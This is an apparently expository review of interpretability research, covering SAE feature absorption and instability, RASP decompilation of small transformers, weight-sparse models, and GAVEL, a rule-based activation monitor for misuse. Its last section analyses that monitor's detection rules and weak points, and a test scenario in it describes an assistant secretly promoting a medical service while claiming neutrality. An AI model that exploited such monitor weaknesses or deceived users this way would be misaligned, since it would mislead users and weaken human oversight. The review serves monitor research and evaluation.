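These scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because the graphs had to pick out the few active tokens in long passages, which is much harder than a balanced test. But both studies find that token-based rules work best in the layers nearest the input. Foote and colleagues' explanation is that later neurons respond to more abstract concepts and longer contexts. Their model used an activation function designed to reduce polysemanticity, so an ordinary model might give worse results.

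The graphs are easy to search, and a search turned up a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they repeat an earlier sequence. A polysemantic neuron can appear as several unconnected graphs, such as one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. However, the method uses only passages on which the neuron fires, so it cannot find an exception like "twitter". Finding such exceptions is the main advantage of starting from the weights.

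### Exceptions created by the dictionary

Some exceptions may come from the SAE rather than the model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that appears to mean "starts with S". It has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier, but it stays off on the word "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active there and also carries the first-letter information. When the researchers removed this second feature, the model's ability to name the letter fell sharply. Removing everything in the feature except its first-letter direction had no significant effect.

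They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty that keeps SAE features sparse. Take two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{p}$ for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ for "short", and suppose the activation for "short" is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. An SAE can represent this activation with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2. It can also give the "short" feature the direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ and use it alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short". In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature failed to fire whenever both were present.

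Absorption can affect any feature that always accompanies a more specific one, and grammar has many such features. Every occurrence of "children" is plural, so a feature for the word "children" could absorb the plural information and leave the general plural feature off. A rule that relied on the general feature would then miss "children", even though the model represents the word as plural.

Feature splitting, where one property has several features, is less harmful than absorption. For example, an SAE may have one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". An auditor then needs two rules instead of one, but each is easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it. In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed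 Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the specific features, so gaps in its general features increase the reconstruction error. Training this way reduces absorption but does not eliminate it.

Friedman and colleagues note that their "twitter" rule resembles Chanin and colleagues' results. The attention scores come from GPT-2's weights, so "twitter" would draw attention away from "://" whichever output dictionary one used. But the value score depends on the output dictionary. A dictionary with a more general feature for web addresses might give "twitter" a positive value score, and the exception would disappear. To tell whether the exception comes from the model or the dictionary, one would have to check whether a different output feature activates on "twitter.com" instead.

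### A different seed, a different list

The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these values. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. SAEs with the ReLU and the penalty described in the first section were more stable than top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

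A skip-gram rule has a query feature, a key feature and an output feature. If each had an independent 30% chance of reappearing after retraining, only about 3% of the rules would reappear in the same form. This estimate is pessimistic, because GPT-2's dictionaries are much smaller than Llama's and the features in a useful rule may be more stable than average. Two auditors with different SAEs could still get different lists of rules for the same head, and both lists could predict its behavior equally well.

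A newer study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the important features are also the more reliable ones. It estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one appears in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms. A group of unstable features could still correspond to the same small set of dimensions in every run, even though each SAE divided those dimensions into different features.

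This is a problem for rules about tokens, because features that respond to one rare word are the easiest to describe exactly. An extraction method that selects features by how well a short rule predicts them may favour the features that matter least and change most between runs. Reporting each feature's stability along with its F1 would show whether this happens.

### Explaining attention on a single prompt

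Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used the same decomposition of attention a few months before the GPT-2 study, but to explain individual answers instead of extracting general rules. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they split each attention score in Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of query and key features, and calculated how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another. Together, these measurements show which heads move a piece of information and which features made them attend to it.

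In one prompt, the model has to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. When they weakened a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads and added a "red" one, the attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

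This intervention provides the causal evidence that the GPT-2 rules lack, but only for a handful of prompts. It also shows why one pair of features per rule may be too few. In the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the head that retrieves "Sue" responds to two matches, one between "Mary" and the token after an earlier "Mary", and one between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Their contributions add up, so a strong match on one can offset a weak match on the other. The method also lists negative contributions but can't automatically identify the important ones, so Kamath and colleagues had to look for them by hand. Extracting absence rules from weights therefore complements their method.

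A program can express more than a list of pairs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write short Python programs that predict where a head attends, given only the text. For each head, they chose the best program from the whole collection and measured its overlap with the real attention, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap for GPT-2 small is 0.69 in the main text and 0.61 in the appendix. When they replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best-matched heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across three models.

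Replacing attention heads with programs is a stronger test than predicting activations, because an error in a program can spoil the output. But many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first token and may do little. On question-answering tasks, replacing heads in GPT-2 with programs gave nearly the same results as deleting them, until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. The programs also describe only where a head attends, not what it copies from there. So far, programs have replaced whole models only in much smaller networks.

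### Whether an auditor can read a hundred rules

The entries in a list of about 100 skip-gram rules are joined by "or", so an auditor can check each one separately, search for a particular word, or compare the lists of two features. Where one pair dominates, as with "If" and "then", the auditor may need only the first entry.

Other features are harder to read as rules. One in the first layer is active in passages about cars, and its best key is "vehicle". The queries that attend to this key most are "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate". "Vehicles" and "truck" are the next best keys, each with its own queries, including "seat" and "Bra", perhaps the start of "Brake". Each line is easy to understand, but a reader will summarise them as "something to do with vehicles". This summary is the kind of informal judgement that the rules were supposed to replace. It also differs from the condition that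 the researchers tested, so its precision and recall may be quite different.

Above the first layer, the entries refer to SAE features instead of tokens, so a list of 100 pairs can mention up to 200 features, each needing a description. Friedman and colleagues suggest replacing the features of one layer with the rules of the layer below, but the lists grow at each step, and the replacement is only approximate because it has to ignore the MLPs. The 144 output dictionaries contain 294,912 features. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads of a very small model would have more than 29 million rules, so an auditor would have to know in advance which features to read.

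The study did not test whether people can understand the lists or use them to predict GPT-2's behaviour. One could test this by giving some readers a list and others only example passages, then comparing their predictions on new passages, including near misses. It would also be useful to measure how much F1 remains after someone condenses 100 pairs into a sentence.

For most features, then, the list is more useful for checking a proposed label by computer than for explaining the feature to a person. Such a check could show, for example, that a feature labelled "end of a web address" activates only if a particular token appears earlier. But the conditions Friedman and colleagues scored consist only of skip-gram rules, so the list would omit the "twitter" exception. They did not measure whether adding absence rules improves precision.

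## Programs recovered from small transformers

A single attention feature in GPT-2 small may need a hundred skip-gram rules, but some whole models can be described much more briefly if they are small and have learned only one task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned trained transformers into programs, some only three or four lines long. They call this decompiling, the term programmers use for recovering source code from compiled software. Like the researchers who extracted automata from recurrent networks, they used tasks with known rules.

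### A programming language for transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced it in 2021. Theorists use it to study which tasks transformers can solve, and a 2023 compiler, Tracr, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang and colleagues defined a variant called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) to do the reverse and recover programs from transformer weights.

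Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position in the input, `token` holds a vector with a 1 for the symbol at that position and a 0 for every other symbol, and `pos` encodes the position's number in the same way. Four operations build on these variables.

*Select* scores how well an earlier position $s$ matches the current position $i$:

$$\alpha(i,s) = \mathbf{v}_q(i)^\top A\, \mathbf{v}_k(s)$$

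The matrix $A$ is a table of scores. If both variables are `token` and $A$ has high values only on its diagonal, the operation finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If both are `pos` and the high values are one step off the diagonal, it finds the preceding position.

*Aggregate* converts the scores into weights, as an attention head does, and averages a variable $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{v}(i) = \sum_{s\le i} \frac{\exp \alpha(i,s)}{\sum_{s'\le i}\exp\alpha(i,s')}\,\mathbf{w}(s)$$

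Without a selector, all weights are equal. Averaging `token` then gives each symbol's share of the text so far.

An *element-wise operation* applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP does. *Project* turns a variable into scores for the next symbol. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities when there is one right answer, and a sigmoid converts each score into a yes or no when several symbols are allowed.

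Most entries in these variables stand for particular symbols or positions, so a reader doesn't have to guess their meaning from example passages, as they would with SAE features.

### From weights to lines of code

A token's vector is a sum of contributions, one for each path from the input through the heads and MLPs. D-RASP keeps a separate variable for each path, and multiplying the weight matrices along the paths gives the program's tables. If the columns of $E$ are the symbols' vectors, a first-layer head matches symbols to symbols using the table $E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E$.

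One step prevents the contributions from separating so neatly. Before a vector enters an attention layer or MLP, layer normalisation subtracts its mean and divides it by its standard deviation, which depends on all contributions together. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this division:

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(\mathbf{x})+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (\mathbf{x}-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

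Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma'$ is the new constant. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, any GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input.

This exact program can be very long. In a model with four heads per layer, every variable can skip the heads or pass through any one of them, and the result can skip the MLP or pass through it. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and each head needs a selector for every pair of variables. The program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

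Most of these lines are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues put a trainable gate on each connection and closed as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, so pruning is a causal intervention. They pruned whole components first, then paths, then pairs of queries and keys, so they never had to write out the full program. After both of these models had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced them to the same three lines.

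The last step replaces the learned tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position", wherever the program still matches the model. In the published programs, this succeeded for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the others from heat maps and sample inputs.

### The most frequent character

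In this task, the model reads a string of letters between a start marker and a separator, then names the most common letter. Leaving out a detail about the markers, the program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is "caba". At the separator, the model has read six symbols including the two markers, so `a1` is 2/6 for "a" and 1/6 for "b", "c" and each marker. The second line ignores the markers and multiplies each letter's share by 10,000. This gives "a" a score of 3,333 and "b" and "c" scores of 1,667 each, so the softmax assigns "a" practically all of the probability.

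### Brackets nested to depth four

The second program handles strings of matched brackets nested at most four deep. At each step, the model has to predict which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string.

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line again gives shares, but depth is a difference between counts. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of symbols so far, which makes it possible to convert shares into counts. With $p_($, $p_)$ and $p_0$ as the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, the element-wise operation allows an opening bracket when $p_( - p_) < 4p_0$, a closing bracket when $p_( > p_)$, and the end when $p_( = p_)$. The table traces the string "(((())))".

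| Read so far | $p_($ | $p_)$ | $p_0$ | "(" allowed | ")" allowed | End allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ( | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| (((( | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | No | Yes | No |
| (((() | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| (((()))) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | Yes | No | Yes |

Huang and colleagues inferred the three conditions from sample inputs, because no function in their library matched this operation. The program agrees with the model on 99% of strings of up to 150 symbols. It may not hold for longer strings, because one bracket changes the difference in shares by only 1 divided by the number of symbols, so the operation has to detect smaller differences as the string grows.

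The program's answers are yes or no, but its conditions compare graded quantities, much like the line-break rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reducing `a1` to whether each share is above zero would record only whether each kind of bracket had occurred. A theorem in the paper shows that, given rounding and a few other restrictions, D-RASP can express the same functions as C-RASP, an earlier variant whose programs contain only counts and yes-or-no values. But the proof introduces a separate yes-or-no condition for every value that each entry of a variable can take, so the resulting rules would be far harder to read than the four lines above.

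### Which models can be decompiled

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained small models with up to 108 combinations of settings on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and kept the one that generalised best to longer inputs. They counted a model as generalising if it solved at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols. They counted decompilation as successful if the program made the same prediction as the model, at every position that counts, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols, a threshold they chose by common sense.

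| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the 17 successes are easy. For three of the formal languages, the program uses no attention. One of these languages consists only of 1s, and its program is a fixed set of scores. The other two programs are tables of which symbol may follow which. Some of the failures are also uninformative, because there was little reason to expect a simple algorithm in a model that had not learned its task well. The model for binary addition solved only half of the inputs even at the lengths it was trained on, and the model for one of the formal languages solved 68%.

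The most readable version of a program can be less faithful to the model than the pruned version. After the library replacements, programs matched their models on 95% of inputs on average. But the match fell from 92% to 80% for a program that takes three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. An auditor would need the score for the version they read.

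The programs seem more stable across training runs than SAE features. Ten models trained on the most-frequent-character task from different random starting values had seven different circuits after pruning but only one program, because the program doesn't record which head performs the computation. Programs varied more on harder tasks. There were four among seven decompiled models that copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats.

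### Why readable models generalise

Theorists had predicted this link, conjecturing that a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. An instruction such as "average all symbols so far" works equally well for 20 or 120 symbols. By contrast, a model that has learned many separate fixes for the first 50 positions has no short description, and its fixes don't cover later positions.

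The test itself might explain part of the pattern. A program has to match the model's behaviour on long inputs, where a model that doesn't generalise makes errors that may follow no rule. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on longer ones. When the program only had to match the model on the short inputs, they could decompile three of the models. They still couldn't decompile the other three, so the computation in those models appears to be complicated even where their answers are right.

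The link between generalising and being decompilable also has exceptions in both directions. Huang and colleagues retrained ten models for the interleaved majority votes and decompiled two, although none of the ten generalised. All ten models they retrained for the copying task with unique pairs generalised, but they decompiled only seven. The overall pattern is inconvenient for auditors, because models that fail on unusual inputs most need explaining and tend to be the hardest to read.

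### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on models that don't generalise to the models rather than to the method. They acknowledge that the method can also miss a short program that exists, for example if the model needs layer normalisation. The five formal-language models that generalised but could not be decompiled show how hard it is to tell whether a failure is due to the model or the method.

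One of the five models handles brackets nested to depth three. The method worked for depths two, four and twelve, and replacing the 4 with a 3 in the program above would solve the task. So a short program exists, but this model may compute something else, or the same thing in a way that depends on normalisation. Another of the five learned a language that, according to theory, C-RASP cannot express, so the lack of a program is expected. Huang and colleagues suspect that this model scored perfectly only because the test lacked hard cases. The method fails on both models because replacing the normalisation changes their answers too much.

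### The distance to language models

In a post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the result to a "controllable setting of small models and simple tasks". Huang and colleagues doubt that simple RASP programs could express a whole language model, because its training data involve things as varied as grammar and world knowledge. Their method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current models don't use.

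They think it plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for individual algorithmic tasks, but have not tested this. Their evidence is a program that copies strings in which no symbol repeats. The program first attaches to each position the symbol before it, then finds the position whose attached symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. Induction heads, a well-known type of attention head in real language models, do the same. This is not evidence for a comparable program for subject–verb agreement, where an attention head first has to find the subject.

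### Whether two programs are the same explanation

Several different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so a matching program is not necessarily the one the model runs. Pruning narrows the choice because every line of the recovered program comes from the model's own weights. But the algorithm can change during training. At step 3,300, a model that copies strings with unique pairs used two separate matches and added their scores. By the end of training, its MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable and matched on that. Accuracy on the longest inputs barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.7%, so an auditor watching only the model's behaviour would not have noticed that the earlier explanation no longer applied.

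Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check how often two variants of one model have more similar activations to each other than to a variant of the other model. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are these shares for the two models, the score is:

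$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar than variants of different models, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. However, the formula would also give 1 if one share were 1 and the other 0, so a score of 1 does not by itself show that the models share an algorithm.

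Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on models that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the numbers and two that count duplicates, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguish the programs, but their congruity scores do. The scores were high between models with the same program, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

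They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task from Wang and colleagues' circuit study. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to a larger one. However, they made the variants by changing components outside circuits that others had already found, so the method depends on someone finding the circuit first.

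In one experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts different kinds of token. Congruity was 0.48 for all tokens and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. For articles and prepositions it was no higher than for tokens in general, which they had expected because they think these words depend heavily on meaning. The result suggests that GPT-2 may not use a purely grammatical computation even when it predicts words whose function is mainly grammatical.

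### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a model whose design makes it readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) modified the transformer so that ordinary training produces a network that can be converted automatically into a discrete program. The network's variables and attention are discrete, and each head's output stays separate instead of being added to the others. This removes the main obstacles that Huang and colleagues had to work around, but only for models built this way. A 2025 successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs, is meant to close the gap between performance and interpretability, and the Discrete Transformer followed in 2026.

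Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a milder restriction to language models trained on Python code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries of every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others.

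To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations and, for each task, pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still solved it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without forced zeros) with similar prediction error. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average activation preserved performance, and removing the circuit severely damaged it. The circuits therefore meet the causal requirement and cover most of the behaviour, at least on these narrow tasks.

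One circuit uses only nine weights to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit is very close to an explicit rule, but its components have 41 connections in total, so they may also have other functions.

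Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second applies a threshold to the result. This resembles the program for nested brackets, but the circuit doesn't correct for length, so the average shrinks as the list grows. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability.

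For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes it more readable but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve on both counts, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

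For existing models, they suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Their results with this method are preliminary. A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), tests whether a person can interpret a single weight. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were interpretable, but this was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, in which Solinsky and Pakhomov had traced grammatical number.

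## Logical rules over detected concepts as a safety monitor

So far, researchers have recovered whole programs only from small transformers or from models built to be readable. For larger models, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead wrote the rules themselves and trained a classifier to detect, from a language model's activations, when a rule's conditions hold. Their rules therefore specify what the monitor should do rather than describe how the model works. An example is to refuse if the model is creating content and telling someone to click a link.

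The idea comes from cybersecurity, where tools such as Snort and YARA detect attacks using rules that defenders write and share. Developers of activation monitors usually work with broad categories instead. For example, they might train a classifier on the model's activations from a collection of hateful texts. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such a classifier may also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, and that it doesn't explain why it flagged a text.

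GAVEL breaks misuse down into "cognitive elements", which are interpretable units of the model's behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing taxes. The study uses 23 of them: seven directives to the user (to buy or click something, for instance), three tasks, six kinds of behaviour and seven topics. Rules can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", though none of the study's nine rules uses "not". Five of the nine are:

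| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | Write an SQL query AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Tax authority scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of the seven directives |

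### From example sentences to a yes or no

Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each element. A typical text for threats would be "You will regret this unless you pay me." When the monitored model merely read these texts, its activations matched the intended element poorly, so the researchers told it to think about the element while revising the text and recorded the activations of the tokens it generated.

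For each token, the method joins the attention outputs of several layers (13 to 26 in Mistral-7B, an openly available model) into one long vector. Detectors trained on these outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors trained on activations inside the MLPs.

The classifier is a small recurrent network that reads five tokens at a time and computes a probability for each of the 23 elements. In training, every text counts as positive for its own element and negative for the other 22. The threat above also demands money, but it is labeled only as a threat. The classifier still learned to detect several elements at once, and 54% of the misuse conversations it detected contained tokens with more than one. The training data include no ordinary text. Rozenfeld and colleagues count this as an advantage because it saves work, but it also means the classifier is never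 trained on examples where all 23 elements are absent.

A threshold then turns the probabilities into yes or no. If $p_\tau(c)$ is the probability of element $c$ at token $\tau$, and $\theta_c$ is the threshold for that element, the monitor records:

$$s_t(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_\tau(c) > \theta_c \text{ for at least one token } \tau \text{ in the window} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

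The window usually covers the whole conversation up to token $t$. The researchers set the thresholds using 50 misuse conversations from each category and 20 checked dialogues for each element. The rules use only the zeros and ones in $s_t$.

### The phishing rule on a short conversation

Suppose a user asks for an email to a bank's customers. The table shows invented probabilities for three parts of the model's answer, with a threshold of 0.5 for every element.

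| Part of the email | Create content | Click/enter | Provide/give | Personal information | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line and greeting | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | False |
| Warning that the account will close | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | False |
| Request to click a link | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.40 | True |

After the greeting, only "create content" is on, so the bracketed part of the rule is false. The link then activates "click/enter". By then the probability of "create content" has fallen below the threshold, but the monitor has kept the 1 it recorded at the greeting. The rule becomes 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), which is true, and the monitor can stop the model. An auditor can see which elements triggered the alarm and at which tokens.

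The same rule would fire on an invitation to a school fair with a sign-up link. It doesn't require the two elements to belong to the same piece of text, so it would also fire if the user first asked for a poem and later for help with a forgotten password, and the model told them to click "reset".

A rule without "not" also stays true once it has become true, if the window covers the whole conversation, so false alarms can only accumulate. If a detector wrongly fired on one five-token segment in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly fire at least once in 33% of conversations with 400 segments. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a shorter window may suit some rules better.

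The paper's readable version of the phishing rule differs from the formula that the monitor evaluates. The readable version lists directives to click, to grant something and to give personal information. The formula contains "provide/give", which is a different element from "grant/approve", and treats personal information as a topic. A CV contains personal information and is also created content, so it satisfies the formula without directing anyone to do anything.

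### Results on Mistral-7B

The main test covers nine kinds of misuse: phishing, SQL injection, encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, and scams involving taxes, romance and e-commerce. For each one, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 misuse conversations, including the 50 used to set thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects. For racism, the harmless conversations include questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked the conversations.

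The table compares GAVEL with three of the other methods in the study. The plain activation classifier uses the same kind of activations as GAVEL but predicts the misuse category directly. Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool read only the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse detected and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

| Method | Mean AUC | Mean balanced accuracy | False positives, similar conversations | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogSum |
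|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain activation classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

GAVEL's AUC lead over the plain classifier comes almost entirely from two categories, phishing (0.99 against 0.89) and election propaganda (0.99 against 0.90). Both average 0.99 across the other seven. At the thresholds the researchers used, the plain classifier also flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged practically none. Breaking misuse into elements therefore seems to help most where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

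The AUC does not measure the yes-or-no rules, however. To compute it, the researchers gave each rule a graded score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its $k$ elements:

$$S = \big(p(c_1)\, p(c_2) \cdots p(c_k)\big)^{1/k}$$

The score is 0.9 when both probabilities are 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The formula applies to rules that use only "and", but six of the nine rules also contain "or". Balanced accuracy is the better measure of the Boolean rules, and GAVEL leads on it by 0.96 to 0.92. The plain classifier does better on SQL injection and tax scams.

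All these tests use conversations in the style of one language model, which also wrote the example texts for the elements. Mistral, the monitored model, apparently processed finished dialogues rather than writing its own answers. If so, the results show that GAVEL can detect a threat in text Mistral is reading, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect when Mistral is about to write a threat itself.

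### Other models, languages and policies

The example texts and rules don't depend on a particular model, so Rozenfeld and colleagues reused them for Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, but they had to record new activations and train a new classifier for each model. The rules detected the same categories of misuse in all of them, though the signals from smaller models were sometimes noisier.

For languages, even the classifier stayed the same. The researchers trained it on English texts and tested four categories in Spanish and Mandarin:

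| Misuse | Detected, English | Detected, Spanish | Detected, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Phishing | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Delusions | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Tax authority scam | 86% | 97% | 98% |

False positives stayed at or below 2%. This fits the earlier evidence that models share features across languages.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that uses language models to write new elements, example texts and rules from a policy description. On samples from existing safety benchmarks, the resulting monitors detected 97% of politically risky texts and 91 to 98% of hate speech, but only 76% of phishing guidance. They reported no false positive rates for these samples, so the results don't show how well the monitors distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

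A harder example is an assistant that secretly promotes a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice. The rule requires healthcare as a topic, deception or promotion, and trust-building or role-playing. It detected 73% of 250 such conversations with 1% false positives, while GPT-4, reading only the text, detected 24% with no false positives. The rule needed elements not among the original 23. An operator can combine existing elements into a new rule without retraining, but adding a new element requires new texts and a retrained classifier.

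### When misuse is rare

GAVEL's near-zero false positive rate in the category tests does not carry over to general conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran it on 1,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instructional chats, and DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations, the highest rate of the ten methods compared, while the other nine stayed at or below 5%. It flagged only 0.8% of the DialogSum conversations, but instructional chats are closer to what people ask of an assistant. Instructional chats also contain more requests to write something, which turn on "create content", an element in four of the nine rules. Training the classifier without ordinary text may also have contributed to the false positives.

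The researchers don't specify how they counted false positives, which affects how serious the 8.8% rate is. If a conversation counts as a false positive when any of the nine rules fires, 8.8% is the rate for the whole monitor. If 8.8% is an average over the rules, the whole monitor could flag up to 79% of conversations, if no two rules ever fired on the same one. The first reading is more plausible because it is the natural way to measure false alarms in deployment. In the category tests, each set of harmless conversations seems to have a single relevant rule, so a low rate per category doesn't guarantee a low rate when all nine rules run together.

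The category figures also vary within the paper. For e-commerce scams, GAVEL's false positive rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment on attention outputs and MLP activations. Different thresholds or a retrained classifier might explain the differences, but either way the rate is sensitive to details of the setup.

Even a modest false positive rate matters when misuse is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are misuse, $d$ the share of misuse detected and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is:

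$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, and the monitor detects 95% of misuse with a false positive rate of 8.8%. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 that are misuse and 8,791 of the 99,900 that are harmless. Only about 1% of its 8,886 alarms would be correct. With DialogSum's false positive rate of 0.8%, about 11% would be correct.

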